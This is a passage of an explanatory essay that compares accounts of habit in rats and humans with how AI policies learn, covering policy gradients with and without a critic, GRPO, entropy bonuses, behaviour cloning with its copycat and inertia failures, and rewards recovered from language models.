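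A further model used response times to estimate when the habit had its effect. When habit and goal agreed, people started the trial leaning towards the better-paid key. When habit and goal conflicted, people showed no clear initial lean towards the habitual key, but took longer to settle on the better-paid one. This does not fit well with Zhang and colleagues' proposal that a habit simply gives its response a head start, because a head start should have appeared under conflict too.

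The influence of the practised key is hard to explain by reward alone, since under conflict that key was rewarded only a quarter as often as the other. But the value-based models in the comparison learned just one value for each position on the screen, so the comparison did not test whether people store a separate value for each press at each point in the sequence. At a given point, a person might have pressed the practised key hundreds of times for an occasional reward and hardly ever pressed the alternative. The practised key could then have the higher cached value at that point, even though it is rewarded less often in general. To rule this out, an experimenter could vary the reward for a practised press while keeping the number of repetitions the same.

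### Rivals or parts of one system

The accounts disagree most directly about whether failure weakens or strengthens the tendency to repeat a response, since a single stored tendency cannot do both. The errors in Collins's data favour the repetition account on this point. The effect of reward in Morris and Cushman's experiments requires some process that learns from outcomes, but that process could be either cached values or working memory. A person could have all of these processes at once, each influencing the next choice.

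Chunking concerns a separate question, how many actions a single decision covers, so it can be combined with either of the other accounts. Wagner and colleagues' repetition measure is already such a combination, because it counts how often one press follows two others. Morris and Cushman likewise concluded that chunks and model-free learning complement each other.

Theorists have also proposed ways for the parts to work together. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, one process evaluates the available actions and sequences while another stores how to carry them out, so habits and goals cooperate instead of competing for control. The paper also discusses models in which a planner rehearses past choices and uses the rehearsals to train cached values. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, a simple default policy learns from practice, much as habit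 strength does. This policy copies the agent's full set of choice probabilities, whereas ordinary repetition copies only the action taken.

The evidence therefore favours a system with several mechanisms over any single account of habit, but it does not show that the mechanisms contribute equally to every habit. The human tasks that gave the clearest signs of learning from reward were short, and their rewards kept changing, which gives people a reason to keep attending to outcomes. Overtrained rats have had long practice under stable conditions, and their persistence under omission is easier to explain by repetition or chunking. A single animal could shift from learning from reward to repetition or chunking as training continues.

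Delivering the unwanted outcome and giving the animal new information partway through the sequence would together reveal more about any habit than a longer extinction test. If a rat stops pressing soon after the unwanted pellets arrive, repetition alone cannot be maintaining the pressing. If the rat also enters a tray that it can see is empty, it has probably joined the press and the entry into a chunk, whatever made it start the sequence.

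## Agents trained with a critic and deployed without it

A rat keeps learning while it presses a lever. Many AI agents, by contrast, learn with two networks, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, and their developers then deploy only the policy. If the deployed policy keeps pursuing an outcome that is no longer rewarding, it cannot be using the critic's estimate. Whether it acts on a stored value at all depends on what the policy itself retained from training.

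### How a reward changes the policy

A policy network gives each action a logit, written z(a) here for action *a* in the current state. The usual formula, as *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* gives it, turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = e^(z(a)) / Σ e^(z(b))

The sum runs over every available action *b*. Only the gaps between logits matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two actions, a gap of 2.2 means the policy chooses the favoured one 90% of the time, and a gap of 4.6 means 99%.

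During training, the agent acts and then adds up the reward that follows, which gives the return, R. The critic has already predicted a return for that state, V(s). The difference is the advantage, A = R − V(s), and it scales the change in every logit:

z(b) ← z(b) + αA[x(b) − π(b)]

As in the repetition account, x(b) is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, so the term in square brackets is again an action prediction error. If A were always 1, the rule would strengthen whatever the agent did. The advantage makes the update depend on reward, so a better return than the critic predicted strengthens the action and a worse one weakens it. The formula treats each logit as a separate number, but in a network the correction changes weights that many states share, so learning in one state can change behaviour in another.

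Suppose the network in the lever task starts out equally likely to press the lever or enter the empty tray, the learning rate is 0.1, and the critic predicts 0. The network presses, enters the tray and gets the pellet. The return after the press is 1, so the advantage is 1, the logit for pressing rises by 0.05 and the other falls by the same amount. Later, the network presses 90% of the time and the critic predicts 0.9. Another press now has an advantage of only 0.1 and raises its logit by 0.001. Entering the empty tray has an advantage of −0.9 and lowers its logit by 0.081. Late in training, a rare mistake therefore changes the logits far more than another success does.

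Why have a critic at all? Without one, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) puts it, there is no telling whether a reward of 10 is good or bad. But the critic's numbers do not accumulate in the policy. If pressing earns r₁, the alternative earns r₂, and *p* is the probability of pressing, then the average change in the gap between the two logits is

2αp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

Subtracting the critic's prediction as a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average, which is the standard reason for doing it. The critic can still bias the updates if the training method also uses its predictions in place of rewards that have not arrived yet.

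Once training ends, the agent needs only its observations and the policy to act, so developers can discard the critic. Keeping it would do little to help the agent choose, because this kind of critic estimates the value of a state, not of each action. An agent trained by Q-learning still needs its value estimates after training, because its Q-network estimates the return for every action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The cached-value account therefore describes a deployed Q-network literally. However, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) caution in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that the values such networks estimate are often very inaccurate, even when the networks perform well.

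### Comparing answers instead of predicting reward

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the critic for a large language model is usually about as large as the policy, so it roughly doubles the memory that training needs, and that errors in its predictions carry over into the advantages. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) lists four models held in memory under proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method: the policy, the critic, a frozen reference copy of the policy, and a model that scores the answers. Sometimes the policy and the critic share parameters to save memory. Discarding the critic then leaves the shared layers in place, and they may still carry information about value.

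Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without a learned critic. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores each one. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of answer *i* as

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. GRPO usually applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, a token being a word or part of a word. A useless remark in a correct answer therefore gets the same push as the step that solved the problem.

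Now suppose the four answers earn 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are again 1, 1, −1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an answer that was nearly as good the same advantage as a bad one. Subtracting only the mean would preserve the difference, with advantages here of 0.05 and −0.05. So a language model trained with GRPO may come to prefer one answer strongly even though its training signal never reflected how much better that answer was.

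### What the logits hold

It is tempting to read a logit as the policy's opinion of an action's worth. Under plain policy gradients, that reading fails. For two actions, starting from even odds, the gap *g* after *n* average updates satisfies, to a close approximation,

g + (e^g − e^(−g))/2 = α(r₁ − r₂)n

The right-hand side and the gap both grow for as long as training continues, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.9. A smaller difference in reward only makes the gap grow more slowly.

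An entropy bonus changes this by rewarding the policy for spreading its probability more evenly over the actions. Many developers add one so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. A temperature, τ, sets the bonus's weight. The bonus narrows the gap between the two actions' logits while the reward difference widens it, and the two effects balance when the gap equals (r₁ − r₂)/τ. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap is 10 for rewards of 1 and 0, and 1 for rewards of 1 and 0.9.

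| Average updates (rate 0.1) | No bonus, rewards 1 and 0 | No bonus, rewards 1 and 0.9 | Bonus, rewards 1 and 0 | Bonus, rewards 1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Final gap | No limit | No limit | 10 | 1 |

Without the bonus, a gap of 2.7 could result from 100 updates with a reward difference of 1, or from 1,000 updates with a difference of 0.1. With the bonus, the difference in value can be calculated from the gap, but only once the gap has settled. For rewards of 1 and 0, the gap is still short of its final value after 100,000 updates. Schulman and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01 when they trained agents on Atari video games. At that temperature, the gap for rewards of 1 and 0 would settle at 100, but no feasible number of these updates could bring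 it there.

The result for the settled gap follows from a more general formula that Schulman and colleagues derive. They penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π̄, and the best policy is then

π(a) = π̄(a)e^(r(a)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. An entropy bonus corresponds to a reference that treats all actions alike. When developers fine-tune a language model, the reference is usually the model as it was before, which already has strong preferences, and these add to the gap. If the reference chooses one action 90% of the time and the other 10%, it contributes ln 9, or 2.2. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and a temperature of 0.1, the gap settles at 3.2 instead of 1. Anyone who ignored the reference would estimate the difference in value at 0.32 when it is really 0.1.

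Even a settled policy with a known temperature and reference fixes only relative values within a state. Rewards of 6 and 5.9 would produce the same logits as 1 and 0.9. What is missing is the general level of reward, and that is what the critic supplied. In the formula of Schulman and colleagues,

Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ ln(π(a)/π̄(a))

If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9 and the reference policy chooses them equally often, the trained policy chooses the better one 73% of the time. The logarithms alone give 0.038 for that action and −0.062 for the other. Adding the state's value, which is 0.962 with the penalty included, recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.9. In a task with several steps, Q also includes penalties that the agent will incur later. The entropy bonus that developers ordinarily use does not account for an action's effect on those later penalties, so their networks may not match the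 formula exactly.

The same algebra makes the distinction between storing values and storing a policy less sharp. Schulman and colleagues show that, when Q-learning includes the penalty, its average update equals a policy-gradient update plus a correction to the state's value. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) recovers standard Q-learning by lowering the temperature to zero. At zero temperature, any difference in value between two actions requires an infinite gap between their logits, so the gaps under plain policy gradients never settle.

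Hayden and Niv (2021) give an example in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. Four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may settle by chance on one of the two best actions and end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. You can no longer tell from these weights that the fourth action was as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first.

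### Whether learning from reward counts as using value

Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, argue that an account of behaviour may not need learned values. Their example is policy-gradient models, which improve a policy directly. They think these models explain recent behavioural and neural findings more simply than models that compare stored values do.

Hayden and Niv cite a finding from Palminteri and colleagues that is hard to explain with absolute values. People learned which of two options was more often rewarded and, separately, which of two others was less often punished. Later they had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the latter, even though its value was lower. They had learned to prefer it within its own pair, and a policy stores that kind of preference. Values stored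 relative to the other option in each pair could produce the same choice, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a single common scale than against stored values in general.

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) compared policy-learning and value-learning models of nine untrained mice that were learning to collect sweetened water after a tone. A policy-learning model fitted the mice's behaviour significantly better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters (p < 0.01). The water arrived whatever the mice did, but they learned to collect it faster. In a more detailed model of the same learning, the teaching signal compared each collection time with an indicator of expected performance, so learning still used a prediction, even if it was not a prediction of reward.

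Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object to the label "value-free". Policy gradients don't need a stored value to act, but they do need an estimate of value to learn. The policy-gradient theorem makes this explicit:

∇J = E[Q(s, a)∇ ln π(a|s)]

J is the policy's expected total reward, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. Q, the value of the action, is the weight given to each experience. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, has no critic and instead uses the return that followed the action as a single sample of Q. Fox and Loewenstein call such an estimate volatile because the agent discards it after the update.

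They add that studies of choice often hide this dependence. Most use tasks in which each choice leads straight to a reward, so expected reward and value are the same. In the lever task the two differ, and an update that used only the immediate reward would never favour pressing. The update must instead use the return, which includes the pellet.

The newest paper in the dispute, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026), also places the use of value in the learning phase, but argues that the finished policy still carries information about value because it identifies the actions that maximise expected reward. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the policy is to play each move a third of the time.

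That argument goes too far. An untrained network may also play each move a third of the time, so someone can infer value from the probabilities only if they know that training succeeded. Even then, the probabilities show only which action was best under the training rewards. A devaluation test measures whether the agent can register that those rewards have changed, and information about which action used to be best doesn't help with that.

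Bennett and colleagues describe how a policy acts, while Fox and Loewenstein describe how it learned, so much of their disagreement disappears for a deployed policy. Neither position requires the policy to output a number for how much a pellet is worth.

### A response stamped in by reward

A policy trained with a critic and deployed without it fits none of the three accounts of habit well. It doesn't use cached values to choose actions. Its training weakened actions that turned out badly, which value-free repetition would not do. It also isn't running a chunk, or fixed sequence of actions, because it can choose a new action after every observation. It is closer to Thorndike's law of effect, in which rewarded actions grow stronger. One difference is that training with a critic can weaken a rewarded action. If the critic predicts 1 and the action earns 0.9, the advantage is −0.1, so training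 makes the action less likely.

If this is a fourth kind of habit, it should behave differently from the other three while the agent is still learning. Under plain policy gradients, the preference gap depends on the reward difference multiplied by the number of updates, so increasing either one strengthens the preference.

The accounts differ further when all rewards stop. Suppose the gap has reached 5.2, so the network presses 99.5% of the time, and the dispenser then stops permanently. An unrewarded press is now worse than the critic predicts, so it weakens pressing slightly. But the alternative also earns nothing and loses strength whenever the network tries it. On average the two effects cancel because r₁ − r₂ is zero, so the network keeps pressing, whereas a preference based on cached values would fade. Similarly, in GRPO, attempts that all earn the same reward have advantages of exactly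 zero.

| What changes while learning continues | Cached value | Value-free repetition | Response stamped in by plain policy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward, equal practice | Stronger preference | No difference | Stronger preference |
| More practice, equal reward | No difference once values have settled | Stronger preference | Stronger preference |
| All rewards stop | Preference fades | Preference grows | Preference stays about the same |
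| Pressing cancels the reward | Reverses after a few experiences | Grows until something overrides it | Reverses after about as many updates as it took to form |

The last row bears on the omission experiments. When pressing cancels a reward that the network would otherwise get, the average update is as large as it was in training, with the opposite sign. A network that took 1,000 updates to reach its gap of 5.2 needs about 1,000 more to return to even odds, and one that trained for 10,000 needs about 10,000. Reversal takes this long because the network almost never leaves the lever alone, and a press it was nearly certain to make hardly changes its logits. Overtraining therefore makes the response resist omission even though the learning rate never falls. Dezfouli and Balleine's objection to cached values does not apply to this kind of model-free learner, a possibility they had left open.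 Rats may not learn this way, since they may explore more than a nearly certain policy does.

This may not be a separate kind of habit, for two reasons. First, with an entropy bonus and enough training, the logits become proportional to differences in value and shrink again when the rewards stop, which makes the policy closer to a store of relative cached values. Second, during actor-critic training, the complete agent does store a value, in its critic. The fourth category fits policies trained by plain policy gradients or GRPO, when they are considered separately from the systems that trained them. Entropy-regularised policies fit it to varying degrees.

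### Testing a network that no longer learns

Fox and Loewenstein also argue that a policy-gradient agent is the whole algorithm, including the part that updates the policy, and not just the policy network. By that standard, a deployed network is only part of an agent, unlike a rat in a devaluation test, which is a complete one. Developers usually freeze a network's weights when they deploy it, so no learning rule runs during the test, even if the network receives rewards.

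Freezing the weights rules out learning during the test more completely than extinction does. But the manipulations that were most useful for telling the accounts apart also stop working. A frozen policy without memory gives the same action probabilities for the same observation, however many worthless pellets it has received. It would keep pressing indefinitely under an omission schedule, and so would a frozen Q-network, whose habit is a cached value by construction. This persistence therefore isn't evidence for the repetition account.

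| Manipulation | Can a frozen network reveal the effect? |
|---|---|
| Informing the network that the pellet is worthless | Yes, if its inputs can carry the information and training gave it a chance to learn what the information means |
| Delivering the unwanted pellet, or cancelling food after a press | Only if the network has memory; otherwise training must continue |
| Varying reward size or practice | Yes, but the variation has to come during training |
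| Changing the observation between two actions | Yes |

The result of further training will depend on the learning rule the experimenter chooses. If the agent learned the habit through policy gradients and then unlearns it through Q-learning, the speed of the change depends more on Q-learning than on the habit. The fairest test resumes the original algorithm, with its critic if it had one, and changes only the reward. Unlike a rat, a trained network can be copied, so the experimenter can give devalued pellets to one copy and the usual ones to another, and the groups are identical when the test begins.

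Some networks can also learn without any change to their weights. A recurrent network can use its memory of earlier steps, and a language model receives the earlier part of an episode as input, so either might stop pressing after a few worthless pellets. The network acquires the rule for this in-context learning during training, and the rule need not resemble the policy gradient that set the weights. A quick stop would show that the network can use evidence about outcomes, but not whether the original tendency to press was a cached value or a stamped-in response, because in-context learning may have overridden either one.

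### A habit that keeps its critic

Some systems keep their critic when deployed. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Habi, which turns a slow planner into a fast policy and is modeled on habit formation in the brain. The planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a series of future states. Such planners often need more than a tenth of a second for one decision, even on a good graphics processor. Habi averages more than 800 decisions a second on a laptop's main processor.

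During training, one encoder compresses the current state and the planner's chosen action into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables. A decoder learns to reconstruct the action from samples of that distribution. A second encoder receives only the state and learns to produce a distribution close to the first encoder's. After training, the second encoder and the decoder can produce actions similar to the planner's without using the planner. Habi also trains a critic to match an existing estimate of how good each action is.

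When Habi acts, it samples five candidates from the state-only encoder, decodes each into an action, and takes the action the critic scores highest. Lu and colleagues also tested Habi without this selection step. On the tasks in that comparison, this version did better than ordinary imitation of the planner, and adding the critic improved performance further.

In the terms used for animals, Habi is a hybrid. Its candidates come from copying a planner, much as Miller and colleagues' habit system copies a goal-directed controller, but its final choice depends on cached values. After devaluation, those values would be as out of date as a rat's. But an experimenter could replace the critic with one trained on the new rewards and leave the rest of the habit alone. This is impossible with a policy that has no critic when it acts.

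The replacement critic could change behaviour only by choosing among the candidates the habit generates. To simplify, suppose each candidate has a 95% chance of being a lever press. All five candidates will then be presses on 77% of occasions (0.95⁵), leaving the new critic no other action to choose.

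## Imitation and language-model pretraining as learning by repetition

Habi learned its candidate actions by copying a planner, and reward influenced it only through its critic. Many networks learn only by copying a demonstrator's recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that this method assumes the demonstrator acted optimally.

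Language models also start out by imitation. In pretraining, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Developers often follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which is the same training on a smaller set of good answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classes both stages as behaviour cloning. Neither stage uses a reward, so repetition looks like the closest match among the three accounts of habit.

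### The same error term

Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For one recorded action a*, it is

L = −ln π(a*|s) = −z(a*) + ln Σ e^(z(b))

The loss is small if the network gave the recorded action a high probability and large if it did not. To see how training changes a logit z(b), take the derivative of each term. The first gives −1 if *b* is the recorded action and 0 otherwise. The second gives e^(z(b)) divided by the sum, which is π(b). The derivative is therefore π(b) − x(b), where x(b) is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for the others. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction:

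z(b) ← z(b) + α[x(b) − π(b)]

The term in brackets is an action prediction error, as in Miller and colleagues' model of habit. The whole rule is the policy-gradient update with every advantage set to 1. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) makes the same comparison for supervised fine-tuning, in which every token from the demonstrator gets the same positive credit.

The parallel depends on whether the demonstrator or the network chose the actions. If the network sampled its own actions and received a reward of 1 for each, its logits would not change on average, because increases in the lever-press logit when it pressed the lever would cancel decreases when it did something else. Cloning changes the network because the demonstrator's choices differ from the network's.

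*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) rewrites the fine-tuning update in terms of the network's own samples. Each sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise, and its update is divided by its probability. If the demonstrated answer has a probability of 0.01, the network produces it about once in 100 samples, and dividing by 0.01 makes up for this rarity by multiplying the update by 100. *GFT* (2026) derives the same result and describes fine-tuning as a degenerate kind of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward.

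Wu and colleagues think this weight makes fine-tuned models generalise poorly, so they cancelled it by multiplying each token's update by the token's probability. They trained several models on 100,000 worked maths problems. One small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 15.9% on five maths benchmarks before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% with the modified rule. Under the modified rule, the network learns least from the actions it considered least likely, which have the largest action prediction errors. For these demonstrations, that apparently worked better than learning from every error at full strength.

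Under the ordinary rule, a clone learns to match the demonstrator's frequencies. If the demonstrator presses the lever 95% of the time, the average change in the logit for pressing is proportional to 0.95 − π, where π is the clone's probability of pressing. The change reaches zero when the clone also presses 95% of the time, and the gap between the logits for pressing and not pressing is then ln 19, or about 2.9. Habit strength would settle around 0.95 for an animal that pressed this often, and neither calculation depends on the value of the pellet.

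### A habit score that is also a language model

The link with language models is closer still in the repetition score that Wagner and colleagues used for their key-pressing task. Written out as counts, the score for key *a* is

R(a) = count(a₋₂, a₋₁, a) / Σ count(a₋₂, a₋₁, b)

Here a₋₂ and a₋₁ are the last two presses, and the sum runs over all four keys. Suppose someone has pressed S and then X 50 times, and the next press was K 45 times, M twice, S twice and X once. The score is 0.90 for K and 0.04 for M.

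With words in place of keys, this is a trigram model, one of the simplest language models. If "the rat" occurs 50 times in a text and "pressed" follows it 45 times, a trigram model gives "pressed" a probability of 0.90. These proportions also minimise cross-entropy for a model that can use only the last two items. A network limited to two items in this way would therefore approach Wagner and colleagues' score if it were trained long enough on one person's presses.

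Modern language models use far more than two previous tokens, and most long passages they receive have never occurred before. A table of counts cannot give a prediction for these passages, because both the numerator and the denominator are zero. The network has to generalise from passages that resemble the new one in some way. It is still trained to repeat, but what it repeats depends on which situations it treats as alike.

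### Two data sets for the lever

Behavioral cloning strengthens the actions of a demonstrator, who may have had good reasons for them. In Miller and colleagues' model, the habit system also copies a goal-directed controller, but that controller can still take over when the outcome loses its value. A deployed clone runs without such a controller, so it can respond to devaluation only if it learned to do so from the demonstrations.

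Suppose the network's input includes a signal *u*, which is 1 if the pellet is unwanted and 0 if it is wanted. The gap between the logits for pressing the lever and for doing something else is

g = b + cu

*b* and *c* start at zero and change during training. The two data sets contain 1,000 choices each. In data set A, the demonstrators always want the pellet. In data set B, they sometimes don't want it, and when they don't, they mostly leave the lever alone.

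| | Data set A | Data set B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with the pellet wanted | 1,000, of which 950 presses | 900, of which 855 presses |
| Choices with the pellet unwanted | None | 100, of which 10 presses |
| Learned *b* | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Learned *c* | 0 | −5.1 |
| Clone presses when the pellet is wanted | 95% | 95% |
| Clone presses when the pellet is unwanted | 95% | 10% |

The update to *c* is proportional to *u*, which is zero throughout data set A, so *c* never changes. The clone trained on data set A fails the devaluation test, even though the demonstrators might all have stopped pressing if they had lost their taste for pellets. In a real network, *c* would start at a small random number, so the network's response to the signal would differ slightly, for reasons unrelated to pellets.

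A third data set could produce the same failure for a different reason. If the demonstrators were overtrained rats that kept pressing 95% of the time when they no longer wanted the pellet, the clone would learn that the signal makes no difference. It would have copied a habit, whereas the clone of data set A copied behaviour that might have been goal-directed but lost what made it goal-directed. Both clones give the same result on the devaluation test, so we would have to examine their training data to distinguish them.

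The clone of data set B could pass without being goal-directed. It has learned to leave the lever alone when the signal is on, which doesn't require knowing that the lever produces pellets. A rat in an extinction test has to combine two facts that it learned separately. A comparable test for a clone would leave a combination out of the data. For example, the demonstrators might press one lever for pellets and another for sugar water, and stop pressing the first when they no longer want pellets, but never stop wanting sugar water. If the clone then stops pressing the second lever when told that sugar water is unwanted, it has done more than repeat what the demonstrators did in that situation.

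For familiar outcomes, pretraining text probably resembles data set B much more than data set A, because people often write about changing their plans when they stop wanting something. But text may record what people did but not how they decided. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) gives the example of a passage that states a maths problem and its answer but omits the steps between them.

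Cloning can produce a good copy of an agent that partly plans or of one that acts from habit. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, simulated 100 agents of each of three kinds performing the two-step task. One kind partly planned and another acted from habit. For every kind, a recurrent network trained to predict the agents' choices did so better than every other model tested except the one that had generated them. However, a network does not have to plan to predict a planner's choices.

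### Clones that repeat the last action

Clones sometimes fail to copy even the demonstrator's behaviour that appears in the data. Suppose a driver holds the brake for 20 seconds at a red light and then pulls away, while a recorder stores ten frames a second. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only in the frame where the driver pulls away, so its training loss is very low. But when that policy controls the car, the car stays stopped after the light turns green.

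In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found this "inertia problem" in a driving simulator. Their demonstrator was a program that planned its route with a standard search algorithm and slowed down for pedestrians. The clone received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "take the next right", and learned to steer, accelerate and brake. The researchers then had it drive to set destinations in the town where it had trained and in a new one.

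The command works like the signal in data set B. A separate planner chooses the route, and the clone can reach a new destination because its demonstrations showed what to do after each command. Its training included no information about where the destination was.

In the demonstrations, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped in the next moment, so low speed became a cue for not accelerating. Codevilla and colleagues trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the episodes that failed because the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common with more data. Most of the best overall results came from only 10 hours.

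The extra hours did more than repeat the same lesson, although the result resembles overtraining. Codevilla and colleagues blame the make-up of the data, in which ordinary driving accumulates much faster than rare events. They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which forced it to pick up visual signs of movement and rely less on the speed it was given. In the new town and new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic the rate hardly changed, from 54% to 56%, and some cars still failed to restart.

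Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the same kind of failure in six simulated robots. Each clone received the positions of the robot's joints at the current and previous moments. It needed both because the researchers had hidden the velocities, but together they also revealed the expert's previous action. To measure how much the clones relied on that action, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six robots. For a one-legged hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth as large. One walking clone fell over because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent, and some running clones never started to move. The more predictable a clone's actions were compared with the expert's,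 the less reward it tended to earn.

The remedy was to train a second network, an adversary, to recover the previous action from the clone's internal features, while the clone was trained to discard the information that made this possible. Because the previous action often helps predict the next one, the adversary also received the next action as input. The clone therefore discarded only the information about the previous action that the next action did not provide. An older method, DAGGER, lets the clone act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the clone reaches.

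| Average reward | Clone | Clone trained with adversary | DAGGER, 1,000 questions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| One-legged hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Two-legged runner | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

On a simulated humanoid, every imitation method performed far worse than the expert. The adversary also helped little when the clones worked from images, a problem Wen and colleagues left open.

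Copying the data more accurately did not lead to better behaviour. On the hopper task, a version that used the adversary without the method's other component scored more than twice as high as the ordinary clone (683 against 293), even though its error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times as large. The ordinary clone had learned a shortcut that worked on the recordings but failed when its own actions determined what came next.

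These failures support the repetition account in one respect, because the clones persisted without being rewarded for it. Wood and Neal had also proposed that a preceding action can be the cue for a human habit. But a copycat persists because its action alters the observation, which then prompts the same action again. Each repetition does not strengthen the next, since the network's weights no longer change. A similar loop can also happen when a language model continues its own text.

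A copycat would fail a devaluation test because it hardly responds to any new information. The car that fails to respond to a green light, for example, is not specifically insensitive to the value of its destination. Before calling a clone habitual, an experimenter should check that it changes its behaviour when something other than the outcome changes.

### Does next-token training contain a reward?

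Some researchers think that a clone learns more than how to repeat behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains such a reward. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about supervised fine-tuning.

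The argument starts from the formula for a policy with an entropy bonus, in which the logits reflect the value of each action. If the demonstrators chose their words in this way, the logits that best predict their text can serve as values. With the temperature set to 1, the value of a state is V(s) = ln Σ e^(z(b)), and the reward for a token is its own value minus the value of the state that it leads to:

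r(s, a) = z(a) − V(s′)

Added up over a whole response, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

total reward = ln π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so ranking responses by this reward gives the same order as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them. If one response has a probability of 0.1 and another has 0.01, the first one's reward is higher by 2.3. *Generalist Reward Models* acknowledges that responses common in the training data will get more reward.

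Li, Xu and colleagues used the recovered reward to pick the better of two responses on a benchmark for reward models. It was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-built reward models. On the hardest comparisons, the recovered reward was right 49.4% of the time, about as often as guessing, though three of the four purpose-built models did worse. The language model they used had already learned to follow instructions, so the result does not show what pretraining alone provides. They also trained a maths model by reinforcement learning on the reward recovered from that same model, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

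*Beyond Imitation* scores each token by how much its log-probability differs between the finished model and a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. In one answer about overtime pay, the researchers changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low score. The score evidently carries information about correctness, but it also measures how much the second half of fine-tuning strengthened each response.

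A reward may be recoverable from a network that does not represent it. The same calculation gives a reward for any policy that assigns every action a nonzero probability. Using it, we would infer from Wagner and colleagues' counts that people valued the practised key, and from the inertia problem that the car valued standing still. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning (2026)* lists near-optimal demonstrators among the assumptions behind the proof, and an overtrained rat pressing for food it no longer wants does not meet that assumption.

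If each choice in the lever task is treated as a complete trial, the recovered reward for pressing exceeds the reward for the alternative by the logit gap. For the clone of data set A, this difference is 2.9 whether or not the pellet is wanted, because the reward is calculated from the clone's tendency to press, which devaluation does not change. For the clone of data set B, devaluation lowers the difference from 2.9 to −2.2, but only because the clone's behaviour changes first.

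The behaviour also doesn't determine a unique reward. Adding the same number to every logit in a state changes the rewards that the formula gives but not the policy. *Generalist Reward Models* acknowledges that even full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy would not be enough to identify the true reward, and limits its claims to comparisons between responses. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims to recover a unique reward, but it does so by choosing the smallest of the many that fit, which need not be the demonstrators' own.

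Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat inverse reinforcement learning as ordinary next-token training plus a term that links the values of successive steps. Plain pretraining lacks this term, so it does not train the logits to be consistent across steps, as values must be.

Better evidence for a represented reward would come from the network's internal activity. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers can detect reward signals in this activity. In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues treat hidden states as a source of information about correctness distinct from token probabilities. Such information would matter for habits only if the network used it to select actions.

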